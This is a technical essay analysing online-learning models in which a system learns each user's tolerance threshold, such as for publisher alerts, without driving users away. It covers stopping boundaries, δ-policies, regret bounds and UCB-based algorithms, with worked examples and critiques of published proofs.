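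The formula also shows why the learner can't avoid the problem by testing very gently, because a smaller step reduces the gain in the same proportion as the chance of being refused. The risk for a given gain depends on the width of the interval. A step of 0.01 fails one time in ten when the interval is 0.1 wide, and one time in two when it is 0.02 wide, though the gain is the same. Narrowing the interval therefore tells the learner more about θ but makes each further step of the same size more dangerous.

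### Why looking one test ahead is enough

The comparison so far is only between settling and running a single test. A well-chosen series of tests might be worthwhile even when one test isn't, as can happen in stopping problems. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's notes on optimal stopping, gives an example with rewards of 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two. Someone who looks only one step ahead stops now and misses the 2.

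The chapter also states that looking one step ahead is optimal if, once the rule prescribes stopping, it prescribes stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The threshold problem has this property. Suppose w ≤ (1 − pγ)ℓ and the learner tests ℓ + y anyway. If the user accepts, ℓ rises and the interval narrows, so the inequality still holds. If the user refuses and stays, ℓ is unchanged and the new width is y, which is no larger than w, so the inequality holds in this case too.

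Ferguson's theorem is about choosing between stopping and continuing, but its argument still works here, where the learner also picks the size of each test. Suppose the learner is inside the boundary and may make at most two more tests. After the first, it will still be inside, where a single test isn't worth making, so it won't make the second. The first would then be a single test followed by settling, so it isn't worth making either. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of tests. The result also holds for infinitely many, because rewards after round T are worth at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) in total, which goes to zero as T grows.

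The rule agrees with the earlier results. For p = 0 it becomes w ≤ ℓ. If the user has refused nothing, u = 1, so the learner settles once 1 − ℓ ≤ ℓ, when ℓ reaches 0.5, which is the constant policy. For any p, the boundary for a user who never objects is at ℓ = 1/(2 − pγ). With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.65 for p = 0.5 and about 0.91 for p = 1. The rule also fits Proposition 9, because the stopping width is u(1 − pγ)/(2 − pγ), which rises with u.

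The effect of patience depends greatly on whether users can leave. If users never leave (p = 1), the boundary is (1 − γ)ℓ, which shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. A patient learner therefore keeps searching until it knows θ almost exactly, much like Kleinberg and Leighton's seller. If p is below 1, the boundary shrinks only to (1 − p)ℓ. For p = 0.5, even a learner that values the distant future as much as today stops searching at a width of half the safe action. A longer future increases the value of finding a better action, but it also increases the loss when a user leaves.

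The boundary changes with the reward function and the distribution of thresholds. If the interval is narrow enough that thresholds are spread almost evenly inside it and the reward is nearly linear, the same comparison favors settling when, roughly, w ≤ (1 − pγ) · r(ℓ)/r′(ℓ), where r′(ℓ) is the slope of the reward function at ℓ. A publisher whose twentieth alert adds much less than its first has a small slope at twenty alerts and should settle sooner.

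### The search itself

Schmit and Johari computed the best policy numerically for the running example with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. For a user with a threshold of 0.9, the action rises for a while but never comes close to 0.9, so the search doesn't cover the whole range.

In this example one can also solve the Bellman equation by hand, because doubling ℓ, u and every action doubles the rewards and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratio of ℓ to u matters. For p = 0.5, the learner tries 0.414u until the user accepts an action. After an acceptance, it tries 0.270u + 0.581ℓ, which closes about 42% of the distance between ℓ and the boundary at 0.645u. The first refusal after an acceptance leaves an interval narrow enough for the learner to settle.

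| User's threshold | Actions, if the user stays | Where the learner ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.41, 0.51, 0.57, 0.60, 0.62 and so on, all accepted | Approaches 0.645 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 and 0.51 accepted, 0.57 refused | Settles at 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 refused, then 0.17, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25 and so on, all accepted | Approaches 0.267 |

The users with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.30 show that the learner may never strictly settle. It keeps approaching the boundary in steps that soon become too small to notice. The user at 0.90 would have accepted far more but never refuses anything, so the learner has no reason to narrow the interval from above. In the long run, this user brings in 0.645 per round instead of 0.90. The user at 0.30 ends up much closer to their threshold because they refused once and stayed.

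If no one ever leaves (p = 1), the search goes further and can cross the threshold several times. For example, a user whose threshold is 0.60 accepts 0.58, refuses 0.70, accepts 0.596 and refuses 0.606. The learner then settles at 0.596, having crossed the threshold twice.

Environmental economists have found the same pattern. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014) consider a manager who chooses a pollution level each period. Pollution above a fixed but unknown threshold does damage, which the manager can reverse at a cost. Their computations suggest that an optimal series of experiments can cross the threshold several times before it ends. They also find that when the cost of repair is high, the stopping boundary is the same for an endless series of decisions as for just two. This is what one would expect if looking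 one test ahead is enough, as it is in the running example.

*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) also has a search followed by a fixed policy, but for a different reason. Each user belongs to one of several types, and the system doesn't know which. In a broad family of cases, the optimal policy becomes fixed after finitely many rounds, once the system's belief has permanently concentrated on a single type. The learner stops exploring because it has more or less identified the user's type, whereas the learner in the threshold model can stop with a third of the range still unresolved.

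### Bold and cautious first actions

Schmit and Johari call a policy aggressive if its first action is above the best constant action for p = 0, and conservative if it is below. Numerically, they find aggressive policies when users are very likely to stay. When users are very likely to leave and the discount factor is close enough to one, the policies are conservative. Their calculation uses a grid of actions, which leaves visible errors in the results. Solving the running example by hand, with γ = 0.9, gives:

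| Stay probability p | First action | Limit for a user who never objects | Expected total per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 3.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 3.76 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 4.10 |

As p increases, the first action falls and then rises, passing 0.5 only at about p = 0.86. So for most values of p, users who are more forgiving than those in the basic model should get a gentler first action. The later actions don't follow this pattern, and the limit for a user who never objects rises steadily with p.

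At the bold end of the table, hardly anyone leaves, so the learner can start with an action suited to users with high thresholds and then lower it for the others.

Schmit and Johari explain the cautious policies by the long-term value of users with low thresholds, whom the learner must avoid losing in the first few rounds. This can't be the whole explanation, because those users are worth just as much when p = 0, and a cautious start then only loses money. The value of p also affects what happens when the learner raises the action later. With p = 0, moving from 0.41 to 0.50 in the second round drives away exactly the users that starting at 0.50 would have driven away. With p = 0.5, half of those users stay, and the learner can fall back on 0.41, which it already knows they accept. If it had started at 0.50, it would also have kept half of them, but it wouldn't have known of any action above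 zero that they accept.

This is worth doing only if later rounds matter enough. In the running example, a small stay probability lowers the first action below 0.5 when γ is above 0.5 and raises it above 0.5 when γ is below 0.5.

### The boundary with a patience budget

The stopping rule carries over to Rangi and colleagues' model almost unchanged. While the user will still forgive at least one crossing, the learner loses only one round's reward when a test is refused, as if p were 1, so it settles when w ≤ (1 − γ)ℓ. When the next crossing is final, as if p were 0, it settles when w ≤ ℓ. A refusal can move the learner from the first case to the second, but ℓ is larger than (1 − γ)ℓ, so a learner that already met the condition for settling still meets it, and looking one test ahead is enough here too.

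With γ = 0.9 and an interval of [0.5, 0.6], the learner keeps testing if it is allowed another crossing. If it isn't, it settles for the safe action, as it would even if the interval were [0.5, 0.95].

The boundary doesn't depend on how many crossings the user will forgive, as long as there is at least one. The first action does:

| Crossings the user forgives | First action | Expected total per user |
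|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.77 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 4.08 |
| No limit | 0.58 | 4.10 |

If the user forgives one crossing of the threshold, the learner gets almost four fifths of the gain it would get from a user with unlimited patience. Once the user has accepted an action, the learner can increase it in small steps until the user objects, then settle at the last accepted action. This search takes only one refusal. The learner starts low because a refusal of its first action would use up the forgiven crossing before it had an accepted action to return to.

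Knowing the budget makes a large difference too. With a stay probability of 0.5, users also forgive one crossing on average, but the learner earns only 2.98 because half of its users would leave at the first crossing and it can't tell which half.

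## The fixed cut-off: taking the safe action once the interval is narrow

Computing the exact stopping boundary requires knowing the threshold distribution F and the reward function r, so a learner that is still estimating F can't do it. Rangi and colleagues use a simpler rule that ends every search when the interval reaches the same width, δ.

### The δ-policy and δ-regret

While u − ℓ > δ, the δ-policy takes the optimal action under the Bellman equation for the user's remaining patience. Once u − ℓ ≤ δ, it takes ℓ in every later round. The optimal action can also be ℓ while the interval is still wider than δ. The δ-policy can therefore settle on ℓ earlier than the optimal policy, but never later.

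Write V_δ(0, 1, B) for the total that the δ-policy expects from a new user with patience budget B. The δ-regret of a learner over N users is then

R_δ(N) = N · V_δ(0, 1, B) − (the total the learner expects from the N users),

with every user's rewards discounted as before. The δ-policy knows F from the start, while the learner has to estimate it.

### Two reasons for stopping early

Rangi and colleagues' first reason for taking the safe action is that in a narrow interval, the risk of crossing the threshold outweighs the possible gain. A learner that doesn't know F can't tell how large the risk is, so it may as well be careful.

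Schmit and Johari's partial-learning result only partly supports a fixed cut-off. In the running example, when a crossing is still allowed, the interval width at which the optimal policy stops testing shrinks to zero as the upper end u approaches zero. So for any fixed δ, another test would still be worth the risk for some users with low thresholds.

The other reason is that learning the probabilities inside a tiny interval takes many users. Suppose thresholds are uniform, and the learner wants to estimate the probability that a user accepts the midpoint of a certain interval of width 0.01, given that the user's threshold lies in that interval. Only one user in a hundred has a threshold there. Estimating the probability to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred such users, so about 10,000 users in all. For an interval a tenth as wide, it takes about 100,000. The learner would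 also have to locate those users' thresholds to within a fraction of the interval, and all this could raise its action by no more than the interval's width.

Both reasons apply to a learner but not to the δ-policy, which knows F and could calculate whether the next test is worthwhile. Rangi and colleagues restrict the benchmark anyway, so that the learner's regret doesn't include small gains the learner couldn't realistically get. They compare this with research on robot navigation, where a robot has zero regret once it is within δ of its target. In the threshold model the target is unknown, so δ has to refer to the width of the interval.

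### A bound without a proof

How much does the δ-policy lose compared with the true optimum? Rangi and colleagues put the expected loss per user at no more than

δ² · B · L_r · L_h / (1 − γ).

Here L_r and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of r and F, which limit how steep the two functions can be. The paper states the bound in one sentence without a proof, and its appendix, which proves the theorems, doesn't discuss it.

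At most a share L_h · δ of users have thresholds in any one interval of width δ. If the policy settles at the lower end, it loses at most L_r · δ per round on each of these users, or L_r · δ/(1 − γ) in total. Multiplying these two bounds gives everything in the formula except B. Presumably B is meant to count the narrow intervals in which a search can end. But different users' searches end in different intervals, perhaps as many as 1/δ of them, and the patience budget doesn't limit that number.

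A weaker bound, of order δ rather than δ², is easy to prove. Whichever interval a user ends up in, the threshold is at most δ above ℓ, so the δ-policy loses at most L_r · δ/(1 − γ) per user.

Rangi and colleagues' simulation uses r(y) = 5y, uniform thresholds, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01. With these values, L_r is 5 and L_h is 1. Their bound is 0.01 · B per user, and the weaker bound is 1. A policy that knew every user's threshold would earn 50 per user on average, so even the weaker bound limits the loss to 2% of that.

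### Where the cut-off changes anything

The exact boundary from the running example also applies to this simulation, because multiplying every reward by five doesn't affect which action is best. As long as the user will forgive another crossing, the optimum settles once the width is at most (1 − γ)ℓ, which is 0.05ℓ here. The δ-policy settles at this width or at 0.01, whichever is larger. (This comparison and the loss estimates that follow from it are not in Rangi and colleagues' paper.)

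| Safe action ℓ | Width at which the optimum settles | Width at which the δ-policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The cut-off matters only when ℓ is below 0.2. Otherwise, the optimal policy has already stopped testing by the time the interval is 0.01 wide. If the next crossing is final, the optimal policy stops testing at a width of ℓ, so the cut-off matters only when ℓ is below 0.01.

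This makes a loss of order δ² plausible, even though the loss from a single narrow interval can be of order δ. For example, if the interval is [0.10, 0.11] and a crossing is still allowed, settling earns 10 in total. A test of 0.1025 would raise this by about 0.06, and knowing the threshold exactly would raise it by 0.5 on average. Halving δ would also halve the most that exact knowledge could add.

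But few users are affected. If ℓ is below 0.2 and the interval is at most 0.01 wide, the user's threshold is below 0.21, as it is for only 21% of users. The δ-policy loses at most 0.5 on average for each of them, so the loss averaged over all users is at most about 0.1, whatever their patience. Halving δ halves both the share of users affected and the loss for each of them, so the product falls to a quarter.

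The loss is even smaller for impatient users. If users forgive at most one crossing, the loss is exactly zero in this simulation, because the search never reaches a narrow interval in which the optimal policy would keep testing.

The argument depends on δ being small compared with 1 − γ. The cut-off affects users whose safe action is below about δ/(1 − γ). Once δ is as large as 1 − γ, this can include everyone. A larger δ then can't affect a larger share of users, and the loss grows in proportion to δ instead of δ².

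A very patient learner can then lose more than Rangi and colleagues' bound allows. Suppose r(x) = x, thresholds are uniform, users forgive two crossings, and γ = 0.999999, so that a reward of 1 in every round has a discounted total of a million. By a rough calculation, the best search climbs in steps of about 3% of the remaining distance to 1 until the user refuses, then climbs again from the last accepted action in much smaller steps. A δ-policy with δ = 0.04 settles at the first refusal and never makes the second climb. It loses about 0.008 per round on average as a result, or about 8,000 per user, while the bound allows only 3,200. The bound therefore can't hold for every discount factor, although it seems to hold for the values in the simulation.

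### Choosing δ

On the publisher's scale, 1 is fifty alerts a day, so a δ of 0.01 is half an alert. A publisher that sends only whole alerts can't test anything between ten and eleven, so setting δ below 0.02 makes no difference.

For finer actions, one can use the boundary to choose δ, starting with the lowest-threshold users who are still worth serving well. If these users accept about 0.1 and γ is 0.95, a δ of 0.005 barely changes the policy for them or for users with higher thresholds. The learner then has to know F at that resolution, which takes more users.

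A cut-off proportional to ℓ, like the one the optimum uses in the running example, would avoid sacrificing the users below that level. But when ℓ is near zero, the learner would need to know F in extremely narrow intervals, which the fixed cut-off was meant to avoid.

Sellers who learn what to charge use fixed cut-offs too. In *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets*, Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) consider a broker who sells answers to queries about people's data. The broker works out a range for what each query could be worth to the buyer. If the range is wider than a fixed cut-off, the broker tries the midpoint as the price, and otherwise charges the lower end. The price never falls below what the broker owes the people whose data the query uses. In a test with 100,000 queries, this rule had less than half the regret of always charging that minimum.

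The cut-off can also depend on how long the learner will use what it has learned. Kleinberg and Leighton's seller stops searching once the interval is 1/n wide. In the threshold model, 1/(1 − γ) corresponds roughly to n, which suggests a δ of about 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95 this is 0.05, five times as wide as the δ in Rangi and colleagues' simulation. By the weaker bound, the learner would lose at most L_r per user by stopping at this width, about as much as one round at the highest possible reward.

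If the buyers' valuation drifts, the seller needs a wider cut-off. A seller who charges exactly what buyers will pay loses the sale after even a tiny fall in their valuation. In *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026) therefore have the seller charge δ less than the lower end of the interval and start a new search whenever a buyer refuses that price. If the valuation moves by at most V in total over T buyers, they set δ to the larger of √(V/T) and 1/T.

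With 10,000 buyers and V = 1, δ is 0.01. The underpricing from the cut-off and the margin costs the seller at most 0.02 per buyer, or 200 in total. A buyer can refuse the reduced price only after the valuation has moved by at least 0.01, so there are at most 100 such refusals. A smaller δ would reduce the cost per buyer but allow more refusals. The seller also starts again every 100 buyers, because a rise in the valuation causes no refusals and would otherwise go unnoticed.

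If users' thresholds are slightly unstable, a learner could use the margin and settle a little below ℓ. It could hardly repeat the search, though, because each search uses up more of the same user's patience.

### What a cautious benchmark leaves out

A learner's regret against the true optimum is its δ-regret plus N times the loss of the δ-policy. The same split appears in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which covers problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. If the actions form a continuous range, the learner can restrict itself to a grid. Its regret is then its shortfall against the best action on the grid, plus the total gap between that action and the best action overall. If the average reward is Lipschitz with constant L and the nearest grid point is at most ε away from the best action, this gap is at most Lε per round. The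 learner has to weigh the smaller gap from a finer grid against the time it takes to try more actions.

Regret in the two pricing papers also includes both parts, because it is measured against a seller who knows what each buyer would pay. For a fixed δ, the part that δ-regret leaves out stays the same for every new user, however much the learner finds out about F.

When δ is large, δ-regret can leave out most of the loss that matters. In the running example with γ = 0.9, users who never leave, and δ = 0.6, the δ-policy starts with the optimal first action, 0.58. If the user accepts, the interval is [0.58, 1] and the policy settles at 0.58. If the user refuses, the interval is [0, 0.58], which is also narrower than δ, so the policy settles at 0 and earns nothing more from this user. The δ-policy earns about 2.4 per user, while the optimum earns 4.1. Always playing 0.5 earns 2.5, so a learner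 that did this and ignored every answer would have negative δ-regret.

The first action contributes to the problem because the Bellman equation gives 0.58 for a learner that will continue the search after a refusal, but this policy stops after one test. A policy designed for a single test would choose 0.5. So the δ-policy isn't always the best policy even among those that must settle at width δ. With δ = 0.01 this hardly matters, because little of the search remains when the policy stops.

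Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits*, also define a kind of regret that overlooks small losses. Their lenient regret is zero for any action whose average reward is within ε of the best. They argue that a learner that aims for the very best action explores too much when the problem is large or the interaction is short. If the best action's average reward is high enough, their algorithm's lenient regret stays below a constant however long it runs, though its ordinary regret could still grow by up to ε in every round.

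*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) counts only shortfalls below a level that the learner considers good enough, and also obtains a constant bound. It points out that exploring first and then committing to one action isn't enough for a constant bound. There is always some chance that the learner commits to an action below that level and then loses something in every later round. The δ-policy also commits to one action, but it can't make this mistake when the threshold is fixed and the answers are correct, because the user has already accepted ℓ.

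Merlis and Mannor's ε is the most reward a learner can lose in a round without the loss counting as regret. A δ limits only the width of the interval, so the reward the learner can lose also depends on how steep r is. In Rangi and colleagues' simulation, a width of 0.01 corresponds to a loss of at most 0.05 in reward per round. Their plots show total reward instead of δ-regret, so they already include the reward lost by stopping early.

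## Learning how thresholds vary across many users

So far, the learner has mostly known F, the distribution of thresholds. A new publisher has to estimate F from how its first readers respond, and its tests may drive some of those readers away. A better estimate lets the publisher earn more from later readers, so it has to decide how many early readers to risk.

### One answer per user

Schmit and Johari study this problem for users who leave at the first crossing. The learner finishes with each of N users before the next arrives. If the learner knew F, it would play the same action x* with everyone, so the algorithm they propose also picks a single action for each user and repeats it. Each user therefore reveals only whether that action was acceptable.

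Learning how thresholds vary across users is very similar to pricing a song for buyers who value it differently, so Schmit and Johari adapt the algorithm that Kleinberg and Leighton used for that pricing problem.

The learner chooses from a grid of K evenly spaced actions. For each one, it records the average reward so far and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The sum is called an upper confidence bound, or UCB, and the learner gives the next user the action with the highest sum. The bonus is proportional to √(log t / nᵢ), where t is the number of users so far and nᵢ is the number who received action i. An action tried on 25 users therefore has four times the bonus of one tried on 400. If an action did badly with its first few users, the bonus eventually leads the learner to try it again. If it keeps doing badly, the learner almost stops using it.

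The learner only needs the average reward r(x)(1 − F(x)), which it observes directly, so it doesn't have to estimate r and F separately.

### How fine the grid should be

A finer grid is more likely to have an action close to x*, but it also has more actions to test. To choose how fine to make the grid, Schmit and Johari assume that the average reward has a rounded peak, so that playing x instead of x* loses between c₁(x − x*)² and c₂(x − x*)² per user, for some constants c₁ and c₂. In the running example, the loss is exactly (x − 0.5)².

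Some grid action lies within 1/K of x*, so rounding x* to that action loses at most c₂/K² per user, or on the order of N/K² in total.

The loss from testing depends on how hard it is to recognise a bad action. If an action earns Δ less than the best one on the grid, the learner gives it to about log N/Δ² users before it has enough evidence to drop it. Each of them costs Δ, for a total of about log N/Δ. Now rank the grid actions by how close they come to the best. The gap for the j-th is at least about c₁(j/2K)², so testing it costs at most about 4K² log N/(c₁j²). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only 1.64, so testing all the actions costs on the order of K² log N. Most of this comes from the few actions near the peak, because the learner quickly recognises the distant ones as worse. (The appendix in Schmit and Johari's preprint has 1/j in this sum instead of 1/j². That series would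 grow without limit, but the next line uses the correct total.)

The second-best action needs separate treatment because it may be almost as good as the best, which would make its Δ very small and (log N)/Δ very large. But N users can't lose more than NΔ in total by receiving it, and the smaller of (log N)/Δ and NΔ is never more than √(N log N).

Setting N/K² equal to K² log N gives

K = (N / log N)^(1/4),

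and both losses are then √(N log N). For a million users, K is about 16, which on the publisher's scale means steps of about three alerts a day. The regret is about 3,700 before constants, compared with the 250,000 that the benchmark earns in the running example, in Schmit and Johari's per-round units. The constants can matter a lot, though. As Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note for the pricing version, they depend on the distribution of valuations.

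The choice of K depends on N. If N isn't known in advance, the learner can plan for 1,000 users, start again with a plan for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. This does only modestly worse than if N were known from the start.

### Two thousand simulated users

Schmit and Johari tested the algorithm on the running example's rewards and thresholds, with 2,000 users and 50 runs. They compared it with KL-UCB, a version with tighter bonuses, and with a learner that first observes the exact thresholds of 110 users, earning nothing from them. This learner then works out which action would have been best for those 110 and plays it with everyone else.

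| Method | Mean regret | Share of the benchmark's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB on a grid of 10 actions | 90.1 | 18% |
| KL-UCB on the same grid | 61.1 | 12% |
| Exploring first | 37.2 | 7% |

The preprint used a grid of 12 actions and another refined method, MOSS, instead of KL-UCB. Exploring first had the lowest regret there too.

Roughly 27.5 of the 37.2 comes from earning nothing from 110 users, at a loss of 0.25 each. That leaves about 10 for the other 1,890 users, or 0.005 each, which is what the learner would lose by playing an action about 0.07 away from the optimum. So a sample of 110 thresholds was enough to get quite close to the optimum.

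Schmit and Johari give two reasons for this result. The learner that explores first is given the reward function, while the others have to estimate average rewards. More importantly, it learns more from each user. A threshold of 0.63 shows that the user would accept every action up to 0.63 and none above it. If a UCB learner gives the same user 0.5, it records a success only for 0.5, although anyone who accepts 0.5 would also accept 0.4. Using a grid probably didn't reduce rewards here, since the optimal action of 0.5 was on the grid if it consisted of multiples of 1/10 or 1/12, as in the proof.

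The comparison favours exploring first, because a learner in the basic model cannot observe a threshold directly. It would have to raise its action in small steps until the user left. But with γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.01, this climb would earn about 0.07 per user in these units and locate the threshold to within 0.01. The assumption of zero reward is therefore slightly pessimistic, and a realistic version might well have done as well as the simulated one.

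### Exploring on behalf of later users

If users give warnings before they leave, the learner needs to know the whole shape of F, not just the best single action, because the Bellman equation uses the chance of acceptance for every action in every interval. Rangi and colleagues propose an algorithm called UCB-PVI ("Upper Confidence Bound based Personalized Value Iteration"), which estimates F from a small group of m users and then uses the estimate to choose actions for everyone else. Its simpler version is for hard feedback, where every action gets an answer.

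The learner searches for each explorer's threshold in passes. It divides the current interval into φ equal steps and tries the actions in order, starting from the safe action ℓ and ending with u. When the user refuses one, the learner narrows the interval to the gap between the last accepted action and the refused one, and starts a new pass. Each pass makes the interval φ times narrower. Once the width is at most β, a number chosen in advance, the learner plays the safe action from then on. With φ = 2, β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, the search goes like this:

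| Pass | Accepted | Refused | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.375 | 0.5 | [0.375, 0.5] |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | [0.375, 0.4375] |

In the second and third passes, the learner offers 0.5 again after the user has refused it. This uses up patience and reveals nothing new about the threshold. With hard feedback, a learner could skip the last action of each pass and get the same intervals.

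The number of steps per pass determines how much patience the search needs. Halving the interval takes few rounds but may cross the threshold many times. Taking steps of width β from the start would cross it only once but could take 1/β rounds. Rangi and colleagues require a patience budget of at least log(1/β)/log φ + 1, so that no explorer leaves during the search.

The learner then estimates F(x) as the share of explorers whose safe action is at most x. The user in the table counts as 0.375 instead of 0.4. This makes users look slightly less tolerant than they are, by at most β each.

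For the remaining users, the learner solves the Bellman equation using its estimate of F. If the interval is no wider than δ, it takes the safe action, as the δ-policy does. Otherwise it adds a margin to the estimated chance of acceptance and subtracts the same margin from the chance of refusal. Acceptance always leaves the learner in a better position than refusal, so this gives an optimistic estimate of what each user is worth.

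In Schmit and Johari's algorithm, optimism leads the learner to try actions it knows little about and learn from the results. In UCB-PVI, the estimate of F stays fixed after exploration and the margin is the same for every action, so optimism can't direct the learner towards anything informative. Its main effect is to make the learner bolder than the data justify. Using the plain estimate seems just as sensible in practice.

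### How many users should explore

Exploring costs at most a fixed amount per user, because discounting limits what any one user could have brought in. Exploring m users therefore costs at most m times that amount.

The others lose reward because the estimate of F is imperfect. With m independent thresholds, the estimate's error is on the order of 1/√m, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees this for all x at once. The search adds an error proportional to β. A β much smaller than 1/√m would hardly improve the estimate, so β should also be about 1/√m.

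Next, the learner converts its estimate of F into the chance that a user accepts an action, given that their threshold lies in [ℓ, u]. To do this, it divides by the share of users in that interval, which makes the error larger. Rangi and colleagues assume that every interval of width δ contains at least a share L_c · δ of users, where L_c is a positive constant. Since the learner only needs these chances for intervals wider than δ, the error grows by at most a fixed factor. Discounting then limits how much the errors add up over a user's lifetime. So the loss per user is at most a constant divided by √m, and the total loss is on the order of N/√m.

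Leaving out the constants, these are the costs for a million users:

| Explorers m | Cost of exploring | Cost of errors, N/√m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two losses are equal when m = N/√m, which gives m = N^(2/3) and a total loss also on the order of N^(2/3). Rangi and colleagues' bound has the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Whether another algorithm could improve on this rate depends on the assumptions about F and r.

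Schmit and Johari's algorithm is measured against a benchmark that plays one action per user, while the δ-policy adapts to each user's answers. So although √(N log N) is less than N^(2/3) for large N, their algorithm isn't necessarily better when users give warnings. In the running example, a learner that matched the constant benchmark would still earn 1.27 less than the best adaptive policy from each user who forgives one crossing.

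### What the guarantee is worth at realistic sizes

The constants in UCB-PVI are very large. For the same million users, with 10,000 explorers, uniform thresholds and δ = 0.01, Rangi and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 41 if the guarantee is to hold with 95% probability. The learner adds this margin to a probability, which can't exceed 1. The margin is so large mostly because the formula divides by the share of users in an interval of width δ, which multiplies every error by 100. Bringing the margin below 1 would take about 17 million explorers, and so tens of billions of users if m = N^(2/3).

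The regret bound has the same problem. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the total discounted reward from any user is at most 20, but the bound on the average loss per user outside the exploration group is about 127,000.

The theorem describes how regret grows when N is extremely large. It doesn't imply that the algorithm performs badly, and a publisher with a million readers can't use it to predict its own losses. A simulation is more informative here.

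### Simulations without real users

Rangi and colleagues simulated the hard-feedback version with uniform thresholds and φ = 2. They averaged the results of 5,000 runs for each of several patience budgets and numbers of users. They had no real data because they found no suitable public dataset.

UCB-PVI earned more in total when users were more numerous or more patient. It also earned more than Schmit and Johari's algorithm in every comparison. The gap was small when users left at the first crossing and widened as users became more patient.

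The widening gap is expected, because only UCB-PVI uses a user's refusal to adjust how it treats that user. But the algorithm it was compared with may differ slightly from the one Schmit and Johari proposed. In the plots, that algorithm, like UCB-PVI, earns more from patient users. Patience can't help an algorithm that always plays the same action with a given user, since a user who refuses it once will refuse it every time, so Rangi and colleagues presumably had the algorithm choose a new action in each round.

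The plots don't include the δ-policy with known F, so they show that using feedback helps, but not how much UCB-PVI loses by estimating F or whether this loss grows like N^(2/3). Uniformly distributed thresholds are also an easy case, because no interval has so few users that F is hard to estimate there.

### How long the others wait

Everyone outside the exploration group has to wait until the explorers finish searching. For a million users, Rangi and colleagues' formulas give a β of about 0.05. With φ = 2, the search then takes five passes of at most three actions each, or at most 15 rounds. All explorers can search at the same time, whereas in Schmit and Johari's setting the last user waits for all the earlier ones.

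Rangi and colleagues conclude that the waiting time is proportional to the patience budget and doesn't grow with N. This assumes the budget is large enough for the search, but β shrinks as N grows, so the search needs a larger budget. If the budget is fixed, the learner eventually has to take more steps per pass. With a budget of 2, the condition requires 20 steps in a pass for a million users and about 2,000 for a trillion. If users are patient enough for halving, the wait grows only with the logarithm of N and is at most 33 rounds even for a trillion users.

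The wait doesn't count as regret, because the formula discounts each user's rewards from that user's own first round. This makes sense if the other users arrive after the exploration. If they are all there from the start and get nothing while they wait, a delay of 15 rounds at γ = 0.95 reduces the value of their rewards by more than half. A publisher could avoid most of that loss by sending them a moderate number of alerts during the delay.

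### When users often don't answer

With soft feedback, the learner also has to estimate p₁ and p₂, the chances of a response after an acceptance and after a crossing. It doesn't observe the reward, since that would reveal whether the threshold had been crossed. For example, a reader who leaves an alert unopened may have been happy just to glance at it, or may switch off all alerts after the next one.

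If a user doesn't answer, the learner leaves the interval unchanged and tries the next, higher action. To estimate p₁, it counts how often explorers answered actions at or below their final safe action, ℓ. It estimates p₂ the same way, using actions at or above the final u. Both estimates tend to be too high because they leave out some silences. For example, if a user silently accepts an action above their final ℓ, that silence isn't counted, whereas an answer would have raised ℓ and been counted.

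The learner also can't see how much patience a user has left, so it guesses. After a silence, it calculates the probability that the action crossed the threshold and lowers its count of the user's patience with that probability. Suppose it thought an action had an 80% chance of acceptance, and users answer half the time after accepting and a fifth of the time after a crossing. Then 40% of such tests end in silent acceptance and 16% in a silent crossing, so the learner lowers the count with probability 0.16/0.56, or about 29%. Tracking the probability of every possible level of remaining patience would be more accurate but much harder to compute.

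Even if the learner knew F, p₁ and p₂ exactly, this guess would be wrong for many users, and the learner would sometimes settle too early or test for too long. The δ-policy avoids these mistakes because it always has access to the remaining patience. One would therefore expect a loss per user that doesn't shrink as N grows, which would make the total regret proportional to N.

Rangi and colleagues nevertheless obtain a bound of order N^(2/3) for soft feedback too. In their proof, the loss from guessing the patience is multiplied by the error in the estimates, so it disappears as the estimates improve. They assume that misjudging the patience by one matters at least as much for a patient user as for an impatient one. This assumption fails in the running example, at least with hard feedback, where forgiveness for the first crossing is worth 1.27 and forgiveness for the second is worth only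 0.25. So the proof doesn't establish the N^(2/3) rate for soft feedback, and the rate may well be wrong. The hard-feedback result isn't affected, because the learner can count every crossing.

### Are the users who stayed a fair sample?

Under soft feedback, some explorers leave before the learner has narrowed their interval to β. Rangi and colleagues drop them from the estimate of F because their thresholds are still too uncertain. One of their theorems shows that enough explorers remain. The proof then applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to those who remain, which requires their thresholds to be a random sample from F. They are not, because the search makes a user's chance of staying depend on their threshold.

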